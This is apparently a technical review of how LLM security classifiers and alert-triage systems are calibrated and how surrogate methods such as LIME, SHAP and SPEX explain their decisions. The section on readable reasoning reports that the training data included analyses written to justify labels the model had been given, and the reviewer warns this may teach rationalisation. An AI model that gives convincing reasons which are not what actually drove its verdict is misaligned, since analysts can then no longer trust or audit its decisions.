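All three were overconfident. GPT-4o-mini had a Brier score of 0.38, where lower is better. Someone who gave each of its programs a 14% chance of being secure, without reading any, would have scored 0.12.

Part of the overconfidence arises because the researchers told the model to assume that the code worked, but then scored every broken program as insecure. A model could be right that a program had no vulnerability and still count as overconfident because the program lacked an import. The last column of the table avoids this problem but leaves out 46% to 86% of the programs, depending on the model.

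The study also reports how often a model gave a confidence of at least 0.8 to an insecure program. For GPT-4o-mini, this was 33.9% of all its programs. The share of its high-confidence programs that were insecure is much higher, although the paper's discussion treats the two figures as the same. Only about 14% of its programs were secure, so even if all of those also got at least 0.8, about 70% of the high-confidence programs would be insecure.

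Token probabilities did worse than stated numbers, with errors around 80% for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. They measure how predictable a program's text is, and insecure code can be very predictable. A third method took 20 programs for the same task and used the share that passed the security tests as the confidence for each one. Its near-zero error is no evidence that a model can judge its own code, because the method uses the test results to predict those same results.

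Calibration got worse in larger projects. The researchers asked the models to patch 125 known vulnerabilities in real software written in four programming languages. The average error was about 70% for each model. Many patches failed because they broke the project's build, but even among patches that built, the error was between 50% and 52%.

Siddiq and colleagues then used confidence to select programs for repair. They calibrated the models' stated confidence on half of the tasks. On the other half, they sent programs with confidence below 0.5 back to the model that wrote them. At most 2.4% of these programs became secure, and the repairs broke 7% to 70% of the programs that had worked before. Finding doubtful code was of little use here because the models rarely fixed it.

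### Why written reasoning makes the label nearly certain

Reasoning before a verdict usually makes a model more accurate, but it makes the label's probability an unreliable estimate of whether the verdict is correct. After a model writes "the evidence points to an attack, so the answer is malicious", the next token is almost certain to be "malicious", even if the argument is poor. The token's probability measures how well the label fits the preceding text.

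The uncertainty is still there, but it lies in which argument the model happens to write:

p(label | alert) = sum over possible arguments of p(argument | alert) × p(label | alert, argument)

Suppose 70% of the arguments a model might write about an alert end in "malicious" and 30% in "benign", and the model always assigns a probability of 0.99 to the label its argument supports. The overall probability of "malicious" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. But a team that runs the model once sees a probability of 0.99 for whichever label that run reached. Running the model many times would recover the 0.70, but would take many times as much compute.

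Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested this explanation directly. They took cases that a model had already decided, kept the question the same, and replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different case that had led to the opposite label. Between 92% and 100% of the verdicts flipped to match the substituted reasoning, and the new labels again had probabilities close to 1.

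This also explains why ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem. Reinforcement learning samples many answers from a model and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and found that at least 94.6% of them gave the label a probability above 0.99, so training had almost no moderately confident answers to reward.

One study compared two ways of training small models on 500 examples of content moderation. Models trained to give the label directly had calibration errors between 3.5% and 5.3%, while models trained by reinforcement learning to reason first had errors between 10.7% and 12.2%. For the largest model, reasoning raised accuracy from 88.1% to 88.8% but also raised the calibration error from 3.9% to 10.7%. A modified training method, which pushed the label's probability towards an even split whenever the answer was wrong,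 lowered the reasoning models' errors to between 7.1% and 8.7%.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It argues that ordinary pretraining produces calibrated answers when the model can estimate how likely each answer is before it starts writing, which it usually can't do for hard problems that require reasoning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related practical problem. The study had a preregistered plan to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but then found that any answer named in the reasoning biased the token probabilities.

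Reasoning does the most damage where a filter has to keep false alarms rare. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained a safety classifier and set its threshold to flag at most 1% of safe texts. At that threshold, the classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. In one example from another model, the probability of "unsafe" for a safe text rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. A threshold can't separate wrong verdicts from right ones when the model is equally confident in both.

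*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the same problem in guards that judge images and text. In a guard that reasoned before giving its label, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one. A guard that returned only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%.

Asking models to state their confidence as a number has given mixed results. Hu found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities for every general-purpose model. But Chegini and colleagues found that on several collections it caught no unsafe texts once they limited false alarms to 1%, probably because models use only a few round numbers. If 3% of safe texts get the top score, any threshold that flags unsafe texts also flags at least 3% of safe ones. Combining the scores from runs with and without reasoning worked better and kept most of the advantages of both.

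### Alert triage at CrowdStrike

The largest test on real alerts comes from the security company CrowdStrike. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) used alerts from Windows computers, each alert labelled malicious or benign by people at a large security operations centre. They trained on 388,336 alerts from eight weeks, chose settings on 59,162 from the next two weeks, and tested on 42,686 from the following week. All the authors work for CrowdStrike, which sells such systems, and the study's prompts name the company's assistant, Charlotte AI.

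The system has two parts, both built from the same open 30-billion-parameter model. A classifier reads the alert, writes its reasoning and gives a label. Because the reasoning makes the label's probability useless, a separate scoring model reads the alert, the reasoning and the label, and answers "correct" or "incorrect". The system uses the probability of "correct" as its confidence in the label.

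In one test case, the sensor flagged PowerPoint for possibly injecting code into another program. The classifier's output stated that a normal Windows service had started PowerPoint, that the program was common and that this kind of detection had a very poor record. The classifier labeled the alert "benign", and the scoring model assigned this label a confidence of 0.99, high enough to close the alert automatically.

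Analysts at the centre told the researchers they would let the system close alerts if 98% of those it closed were benign, and let it move alerts to the front of the queue if 99% of those it moved were malicious. For each target, the researchers found the confidence threshold that met it in the two validation weeks, then applied that threshold unchanged to the test week. They compared the system with a version of the same model that gave only a label.

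At these strict thresholds, the system could close 64.8% of benign alerts, up from 21.8% with the label-only model, and prioritise 53.0% of malicious alerts, up from 34.7%. Overall, 82.6% of its verdicts were correct.

The scoring model, or judge, needed its own training. An untrained judge gave almost every alert a confidence near 0.731, and the share of benign alerts that could be closed fell to zero. With a trained judge, even an untrained classifier with a better prompt could close 39.2% of benign alerts.

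General-purpose models did much worse than the trained system on a sample of 1,000 test alerts. Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed, classified 66.6% correctly. It labeled alerts as attacks sparingly, and only 54% of those it labeled benign were benign.

The study calibrates the threshold by choosing a cut-off that meets a target precision on past alerts. It doesn't report a calibration error, so it does not show that alerts scored 0.99 are benign 99% of the time. An analyst can read why the classifier called an alert benign, but there is no explanation for the scoring model's output, which determines whether anybody sees the alert.

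### Thresholds that drifted within a week

The strict threshold for closing alerts met its 98% target in the validation weeks but missed it the following week. The table gives results for closing benign alerts at this threshold and at one with a 95% target.

| System and target | Precision, validation | Precision, test week | Recall, validation | Recall, test week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, 98% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 7.2% | 21.8% |
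| Label only, 95% | 95.7% | 89.2% | 85.1% | 75.6% |
| Reasoning and scoring model, 98% | 98.0% | 90.8% | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Reasoning and scoring model, 95% | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.4% | 74.0% |

If the new system closed 1,000 alerts at the strict threshold, 20 would be malicious at the validation precision and 92 at the test precision. Khanna and colleagues attribute the drop in precision to the classifier, which was 4.4 percentage points less accurate in the test week. They had also chosen the version of the scoring model that did best on the validation alerts, which may have slightly inflated the validation precision. Chance is unlikely to explain much of the seven-point drop, given the large number of alerts.

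The label-only model lost 0.6 points at its strict threshold, but it closed so few alerts that it may have handled only the easiest ones, so the small loss doesn't prove it is more robust. At the looser threshold it lost 6.5 points, nearly as much as the new system lost at its strict threshold.

The drift also makes the main result less impressive, because the rise from 21.8% to 64.8% compares a system that met its precision target with one that did not. For every 1,000 benign alerts, the label-only model closes 218, along with about 4 malicious ones. The new system closes 648 benign alerts and about 66 malicious ones. About one in eight of the extra closures is therefore an alert that people had labelled as malicious.

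A comparison at equal precision would be fairer, but the study doesn't include one. The available figures suggest that the advantage would be much smaller. At the looser threshold, the label-only model closed 75.6% of the benign alerts, against 74.0% for the new system, and had higher precision. The gain for malicious alerts is better supported. Precision was 98.9% for the new system and 98.3% for the label-only model, and the new system's threshold hardly drifted.

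### Accuracy and readable reasoning

Before training the classifier, the researchers used a program to search for a better prompt. Their handwritten prompt was right on 62.0% of validation alerts. When the search rewarded only accuracy, that figure rose to 87.5%, but the winning prompts consisted of rigid rules, such as calling an alert benign whenever the file scored 70 or more on a measure of how common it is. The researchers thought such rules would fail on exceptions and give analysts nothing useful to read.

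They therefore had another model grade each prompt on five qualities, including whether it encouraged reasoning and avoided fixed cut-offs. The search then maximised accuracy multiplied by the lowest grade. For example, a prompt with 87.5% accuracy and a lowest grade of 0.4 would score 0.35, while one with 72% accuracy and a lowest grade of 0.9 would score 0.65. The winning prompt instructed the model to weigh all the evidence together, and with it the model was right on 72.0% of validation alerts.

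The preference for readable reasoning thus lowered accuracy by 15.5 points at this stage, but further training recovered the loss. Training the classifier on its own successful reasoning raised validation accuracy to 81.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 87.7%. Accuracy on the final test was lower, at 82.6%. The researchers did not report how the rigid rules performed in the test week, so we can't tell whether their accuracy would have dropped more or less.

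The value of the readable reasoning is also uncertain. A model graded the prompts used to produce it, and no analyst tested whether the results helped. Some of the training examples only justified a verdict the model had been given. When the classifier got an alert wrong, the researchers gave the untrained model the right answer and asked for an analysis that supported it without mentioning the hint. Another model removed the analyses that revealed the hint. A classifier trained on such texts may learn to write a convincing case for a label without showing what led it to that label.

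### What benchmarks and stored alerts can show

A benchmark lets researchers compare models on identical cases, but the researchers choose what share of those cases is harmful. LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so an operator would have to correct its scores for the share of unsafe texts in live traffic. If only 1% of prompts were unsafe, a score of 0.90 should be corrected to about 0.08.

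A set of real alerts has a realistic proportion of malicious ones, but only for the site it came from. The accuracy and recall figures for the general-purpose models imply that about 61% of the alerts in CrowdStrike's sample of 1,000 were malicious. If the whole test set was similar, the new system wrongly prioritised just under 1% of benign alerts. At a site where 1% of alerts are malicious, the same error rates would cut its precision from 98.9% to about 37%.

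Closures would appear to improve at such a site, where more than 99.9% of closed alerts would be benign only because attacks are rare. The system would still close about 4% of all attacks, so a team that tracked only the precision of closures could think the system much safer than it is.

The labels may also be unreliable. Khanna and colleagues write that an analyst needs about an hour to review an alert. At that rate, labelling the study's 490,184 alerts would take about 245 years of full-time work, so most of the labels probably came from much quicker reviews. Some of the system's apparent errors may be labelling mistakes, and it may also have been credited for repeating such mistakes.

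The researchers ran the system on stored alerts that people had already labelled. In live use, a team would notice a fall in precision from 98.0% to 90.8% only by sampling the closed alerts. Reviewing a random 200 each week would turn up about 4 malicious alerts at 98.0% precision and about 18 at 90.8%. At an hour per alert, the review would occupy five analysts full time.

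## How surrogate models are fitted to a large model's decisions

An analyst who reopens an alert that a model has closed needs to know what the verdict rested on. A surrogate model can suggest an answer even if nobody can inspect the large model, because fitting a surrogate usually takes only queries. Most methods follow the same procedure. They split the input into parts, such as words, sentences or log records. They remove a random selection of parts, query the large model on the rest, and repeat this many times with different selections. Then they fit a simple model that predicts the large model's score from which parts remained. (A second language model can also serve as a surrogate, but the ones described here are simple enough to read.)

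Researchers call each choice of parts to keep a masking. Let x1 be 1 if a masking keeps the first part and 0 if it removes it, and so on for the other parts. The simplest surrogate is then a linear formula:

g = b + w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + wn × xn

Each weight w is the attribution for one part. The fidelity of a surrogate is how closely it matches the model it explains, and the usual measure is R squared. If f is the large model's score for a masking and g is the surrogate's prediction, then

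R² = 1 − (sum of (f − g)²) / (sum of (f − average f)²)

where both sums run over the same maskings. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting the average score every time. A surrogate that does worse than that has a negative R². A fair test uses maskings that played no part in the fit.

The procedure can remove a word by deleting it or by replacing it with a placeholder or something typical, and the model may react differently to each. An empty input isn't neutral either. Llama Guard 3 leans towards "safe" on a blank prompt, and most of Tsegai and colleagues' triage agents dismissed alerts after an empty search. Removing log records could therefore push an alert towards "benign" only because the remaining input looks like a failed search, and the surrogate would then overestimate the influence of those records.

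### LIME and Shapley values

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one decision at a time. LIME looks for the surrogate that minimises

sum over maskings of closeness × (f − g)²

Closeness is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked text and the original, and σ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. Maskings that leave most of the text in place count most. LIME also limits the number of words with a nonzero weight so that a person can read the result. It chooses these words with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the size of the weights, which makes many of them exactly zero. It then refits the linear model using only the remaining words.

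In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME's explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A phishing filter could learn a similar coincidence, such as the footer of one mail service, and its accuracy on stored emails would not reveal the problem.

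Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. They suggest estimating each explanation's fidelity and showing it to the user.

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in game theory in 1953 to evaluate each player's prospects in a game with several players (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). For an email, the method treats the words as players. When words are added one at a time to an empty message, each word changes the score by an amount that depends on the words already there. A word's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the score across every possible order of adding the words.

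The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Shapley value* gives the axioms behind this. The shares must add up to the total payoff, renaming the players must not change what they receive, and a player's share of two games combined must equal the sum of the shares in each. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, carried the idea over to machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that only one set of attributions of the form b + w1 × x1 + … meets three conditions:

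- The attributions and the constant add up to the model's score.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets zero.
- If a feature contributes at least as much in a new model as in the old one, whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem holds only once somebody has fixed the score for each combination of features, which includes deciding how to treat the features that are missing. Two teams that remove words differently can therefore both compute correct Shapley values and get different results.

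Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for long inputs, since 100 words have about 10^30 maskings. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several approximations. One of them, KernelSHAP, estimates the values with a weighted linear regression on sampled maskings, so it works much like LIME but weights the maskings differently.

### Why linear weights miss combinations

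Suppose an email contains the phrases "sign in here" and "within 24 hours". One filter flags the email only if both phrases are present, and another flags it if either is. There are only four ways to keep or mask the two phrases, so one can query each filter on all four and work out the best linear fit by hand.

| Phrases kept | Both needed: filter | Both needed: linear fit | Either enough: filter | Either enough: linear fit |
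|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "sign in here" | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "within 24 hours" | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

If both phrases are needed, the best fit is

g = −1/4 + x1/2 + x2/2

If either is enough, it is

g = 1/4 + x1/2 + x2/2

The two fits have identical weights and equal fidelity. Each fit is off by 0.25 on every masking, for a total squared error of 0.25, and each filter's squared distances from its own average add up to 0.75, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 2/3, in both cases. The constants differ, but a display of highlighted words leaves them out, and in a long email the constant would combine the effects of all the other words.

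Shapley values also can't distinguish a decision that needs both phrases from one where either is enough. They average what each phrase adds over the two possible orders. The second phrase adds 1 when both are needed, and the first adds 1 when either is enough, so each phrase gets 1/2 in both cases.

The surrogate's weights don't show whether the filter needed both the deadline and the sign-in link to call the message phishing, or whether either was enough. The difference matters to an analyst who learns that the deadline is genuine because the sender does close its forms after a day. The sign-in link still supports the verdict if either phrase was enough, but the filter's reason for the verdict no longer holds if it needed both.

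LIME's emphasis on nearby maskings helps a little. Suppose a masking counts half as much for each phrase it removes. The two phrases then get weights of 2/3 each if both are needed and 1/3 each if either is enough. But a filter whose score simply rose by 1/3 for each phrase would also give weights of 1/3, so the analyst still could not tell a pair of interchangeable phrases from a pair of weak ones. Deleting one phrase at a time can also mislead, because when either phrase is enough, neither deletion changes the verdict and both phrases appear irrelevant.

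### Adding combinations with SPEX and ProxySPEX

A surrogate can describe both filters exactly if it includes terms for combinations of words. The first filter is x1 × x2, and the second is x1 + x2 − x1 × x2. But 100 words have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and methods that examine every combination become impractical at around 20 parts.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extended the search to about 1,000 parts. They write the surrogate as a Fourier series, with one coefficient F(T) for each set of parts T:

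g = sum over T of F(T) × (−1)^(number of parts in T that the masking keeps)

The power of −1 equals +1 when the masking keeps an even number of the parts in T, and −1 when it keeps an odd number. For the filter that needs both phrases, the coefficients are 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each phrase and +1/4 for the pair. For the filter that needs only one, they are 3/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each phrase and −1/4 for the pair. The two filters still have the same coefficients for single phrases, but their coefficients for the pair have opposite signs.

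SPEX assumes that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. It chooses which parts of the input to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. It then decodes the few important combinations of parts from the model's scores on the masked inputs. On long inputs, its fidelity was up to 20% higher than that of methods that give each part a separate weight.

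*SPEX* gives the example of the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that weight each word separately treat "never" and "fails" as two positive words, while SPEX identifies the double negative. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two appearances of "trolley". SPEX found that both appearances acted in combination with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle.

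SPEX needs about 20,000 queries to explain an input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many, with equal fidelity, because it assumes that large interactions contain smaller ones. If three words matter as a group, some of the pairs and single words in it should matter too. The researchers checked this assumption on 20 movie reviews and 20 captioned images. When they dropped one part from each of the strongest combinations, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest.

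ProxySPEX starts with random maskings and the large model's score for each. It then fits boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Trees suit the assumption because they build up a combination one split at a time. The fitted trees can number in the thousands, too many to read, but they convert exactly into Fourier coefficients. At each split, the method averages the two branches' coefficients. It also takes half their difference, "absent" minus "present", and assigns it to the same sets with the part that the split tests added.

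For example, a tree for the filter that needs both phrases first checks for "sign in here" and, if it finds the phrase, checks for "within 24 hours". The lower split has outcomes 0 and 1, which gives 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for the deadline phrase. The upper split combines these with an outcome of 0 on its other branch. Averaging the two branches gives 1/4 for the empty set and −1/4 for the deadline phrase, and halving their differences gives −1/4 for the sign-in phrase and +1/4 for the pair, the same coefficients as before.

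ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients, of which about 200 were enough in two of the tests. Its fidelity was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of the lasso. Butler and colleagues chose the lasso as the rival because earlier tests had found SHAP much less faithful, with a negative R². (Shapley values divide up credit for one score, so there is no reason to expect them to predict the scores of random maskings well.)

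The assumption can fail. For example, a filter that flagged an email when exactly one of two phrases was present would have a large coefficient for the pair and none for either phrase. The trees did poorly in simulations that had large combinations but no smaller ones. The evidence for the assumption comes from small models. The language models in the SPEX and ProxySPEX fidelity tests had at most 8 billion parameters, and the GPT-4o mini example had no fidelity score. Butler and colleagues concede that combinations are harder for people to read than single weights, and 200 coefficients are a lot for an analyst to read in two minutes.

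### The cost of explaining one decision

The ProxySPEX experiments used at most 8 × n × log2(n) queries to explain a decision on an input with n parts. For an input with 100 parts, that is about 5,300 queries. Explaining 10,000 such alerts a day would take about 53 million queries a day.

If each masking required a full rerun at the GPT-4.1 triage prices of $0.016 to $0.109, one explanation would cost $85 to $580, and explaining a day's alerts would cost $850,000 to $5.8 million. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

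A team could save the evidence from the original run and repeat only the final judgement. Even at a tenth of a cent per query, this would cost about $5 per alert and $53,000 a day. It would also explain only that judgement, not why the agent searched where it did.

Dividing the evidence into larger parts sharply reduces the number of queries. With 10 blocks instead of 100 records, the same formula gives about 270 queries, or between $4 and $29 per alert with full reruns. The explanation would be coarser, though, because it could not separate two phrases within the same block. The team could also save money by explaining fewer decisions. Explaining only 50 disputed alerts a day, at full detail and with full reruns, would cost between about $4,000 and $29,000 a day. For an open guard model on the team's own hardware, queries cost little more than computing time, so this kind of explanation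 is much more affordable for prompt filtering than for triage by an agent.

### Surrogates built on reasons and examples

An analyst may want to know whether urgency affected the model's decision, however the email expressed it, so individual words are not always the most useful units for a surrogate. *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the surrogate from the model's own stated reasons. The model first classifies a text and gives a probability, a list of reasons and a weight for each reason. LAMP condenses the list to five reasons, changes their weights by small random amounts, and prompts the model for a new probability given the same reasons and the new weights. After many repetitions, it fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from the weights.

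For the DocuSign email, the model might give the foreign link a weight of 0.6 and the urgent wording a weight of 0.3. LAMP would then query the model for the probability at weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and at other values. If the probability hardly changed with the weight on urgency, the results would not fit the model's explanation that urgency mattered.

LAMP works on closed models because it needs no token probabilities. Chen and colleagues tested it on GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, using movie reviews, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and hateful text. The average R² was between 0.16 and 0.42, so the linear formulas left more than half of the variation unexplained in every test. LIME, applied to words, did about as well (0.14 to 0.46). These results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that many language models have locally linear decision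 surfaces.

There is better evidence that the formulas contain some information. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to shift the emphasis among the reasons, then asked the original model for new weights and a new probability. LAMP predicted the probability more accurately than two simple baselines, a constant 0.5 and the surrogate's average prediction. But the same model supplied both the weights and the probability, so the test mainly measures whether its statements agree with each other. Chen and colleagues say they study consistency, not whether the stated reasons caused the decision. The abstract of the 2026 version of *LAMP* also refers more cautiously to whether a model "appears to behave consistently" with its explanations. Testing whether the urgent wording in the email drove the verdict still requires changing the email and checking whether the verdict changes.

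*Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) explains decisions with similar example sentences. Its method, ProtoSurE, fits one surrogate to many decisions and then reuses it. It groups the sentences in a collection of texts into clusters and represents each cluster by a prototype, which it illustrates with the nearest real sentence. For a new text, it measures how similar each sentence is to each prototype, multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds up the results.

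In one example, a hotel review includes a sentence about a spotless room. The sentence has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype for cleanliness, which has a weight of 0.95 towards "positive", so it contributes 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.87. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02. For a phishing email, an analyst might see that a line about an account being closed resembles a line from earlier attacks.

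ProtoSurE matched the large model's answer in 89.58% of cases on average, in tests on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four text collections (movie reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints). Agreement was usually 80% to 85% after training on only 128 texts. The surrogate learns from one answer per text and needs no new queries to explain the next decision, so it requires far fewer queries than ProxySPEX. Training also used attributions from inside the large model, which a closed model would not provide, but leaving them out lowered agreement by less than one percentage point.

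Whether the method would suit alerts is less clear. Wei and colleagues assume that each sentence makes sense on its own, and ProtoSurE ignores the order of sentences. But a log record of a successful login means little by itself and is much more significant after fifty failed attempts. Because attacks are rare, agreement is also as poor a measure as accuracy. A surrogate that labeled every alert "benign" would agree with the triage model on nearly all of them and explain none of the flags.

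### Impossibility theorems

Even an exact attribution may not show an analyst how the score would change if the input changed. Suppose that two models score alerts partly by the number of failed logins, and both give a score of 0.1 for no failed logins and 0.7 for ten. In the first model, the score keeps rising after ten. In the second, it peaks at eight and then falls, because so many failures suggest a program with an outdated password. With zero failed logins as the baseline, SHAP gives the ten failed logins an attribution of 0.6 in both models, even though an eleventh would raise the first model's score and lower the second's.

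Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the case and its average score over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the case, have these properties.

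The theorem also assumes that the model can be any member of a class that includes functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. The feature must vary over a continuous range, or at least take more than a few values, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

Now suppose that someone uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours near the case, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls". Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and specificity the same for the second, both for the least favourable model in the class. Then

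specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. As in the login example, the proof takes any two local behaviours and constructs models that behave differently near the case but receive the same attribution, because they also differ further away, where the baseline lies.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well the methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but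 none of the methods did well on images.

The theorem does not apply directly to phrases, which have only two values (present or absent), but the two email filters show a similar failure. Each phrase has a Shapley value of 1/2 under both filters, yet removing one phrase clears the email under one filter and does not change the decision under the other.

Some narrower tasks escape the theorem. If the model is linear, the attributions are enough. For a sufficiently small change in a feature, the gradient gives the right answer, although SHAP and Integrated Gradients still may not. And for larger changes, one can query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, one can try n random values near the present one and see whether the output moves by more than ε. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the values lie within a distance δ, this test never raises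 a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))^n

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten features at the same settings need roughly 20,000. An analyst who only wants to know whether the verdict would stand without a particular link needs one query, if the model's answers are stable, and a sensible replacement for the link. This is usually a better use of money than a full set of attributions if the analyst knows what to ask.

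Malicious links and urgent wording often appear together, and correlated features like these are also hard to rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Using a readable model from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that teams should not need surrogates at all. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, and any other surrogate is wrong on some inputs. Rudin's example is an explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time, almost exactly ProtoSurE's average, which means that one explanation in ten is wrong and the user cannot tell which.

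A surrogate can also agree with a model's decisions and still explain them wrongly. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not. Such a model would have prediction fidelity, because it gives the same answers, but not attribution fidelity, because it relies on different inputs. The objection applies most to surrogates fitted to ordinary cases, such as ProtoSurE. Random masking breaks the correlations because it produces emails that keep the link but lose the urgency, and the reverse. A surrogate with a high R² over all maskings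 must therefore have roughly the right coefficients, at least for that one email and that way of removing words.

At least for structured data with meaningful features, Rudin rejects the usual defence of complex models, which is that they are more accurate. A model of three short rules based on age and past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Sparse models, such as short lists of rules, are harder to apply to emails and logs, which do not arrive as structured data with meaningful features. A language model can recognise a new phishing pretext that nobody has defined as a feature, which a short list of rules cannot do. Sparse models can still work on messy data, as Rudin found in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and cable records from as far back as the 1890s, and the most accurate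 models were sparse ones built on features that the team had worked out from the raw records. However, phishers change their wording to avoid detection, a problem the grid team did not face, so a security team would have to keep working out new features.

Alerts fall in between, because much of an alert is already structured. In the CrowdStrike study, prompts of rigid rules did almost as well on the validation alerts as the final system with its written reasoning. This small gap suggests that a readable model is worth trying before a team fits surrogates, although a language model was still applying the rules and their accuracy in the test week is unknown.

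A team could also have a language model answer narrow questions about each email, such as whether the link belongs to the company it names, and use a short list of rules to turn the answers into a verdict. The rules would need no surrogate, and an analyst could check a doubtful answer against the email. The language model could still answer a question wrongly, and the rules would miss any attack that the questions didn't cover.

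## Measured fidelity of surrogates for large and closed models

Surrogates can match small security models almost perfectly. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene explained four classifiers that used 32 features of a network connection to label it as benign or as a type of attack. For each explanation, they randomly altered the features 5,000 times and fitted a surrogate to the classifier's outputs. LIME's usual linear surrogate had an R² as low as 0.047, while a decision tree reached about 1.0 for all four classifiers under three of the five methods of altering the features.

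An R² of 1.0 may overstate how closely the tree matches the classifier. The researchers computed R² on the altered samples and describe no separate test set, and a decision tree of unlimited depth can memorise 5,000 samples. They also explained only three connections. But three of the four classifiers are built from decision trees, so it makes sense that a tree would imitate them better than a linear model would.

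Long text is much harder to approximate with a surrogate. Using 5,000 samples for 32 features gives about 156 samples per feature, and a 6,000-word contract would need about 940,000 queries to reach the same ratio. The features of a connection also keep their meaning from one connection to the next, while the effect of a word such as "account" depends on the sentence around it. A team can save money by removing larger parts of the text at a time or by querying a cheaper model in place of the large one. The cheaper model works only if it relies on the same parts of the text as the large one.

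### Reading a closed model from outside

Chlenski and colleagues tested that condition on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They ran five open models themselves and queried the other six, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, through interfaces that return the log-probabilities of the 19 most likely next tokens. Their main test, BoolQ, has 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question.

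Two log-probabilities are enough to recover something about the inside of a closed model. The log-probability of a token is the model's raw score for that token minus a constant C, which is the same for all tokens but depends on the whole vocabulary:

log p(true) = score(true) − C

log p(false) = score(false) − C

An outsider who sees only a few tokens can't work out C, and so can't recover either score. Subtracting one line from the other removes C:

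log p(true) − log p(false) = score(true) − score(false)

If the interface returns log-probabilities of −0.11 for "true" and −2.31 for "false", the log-odds are the difference, 2.20. This equals the difference between the two tokens' raw scores. Each raw score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final internal state, with fixed weights for each token. The log-odds therefore measure where that state lies along one fixed direction, from "false" to "true".

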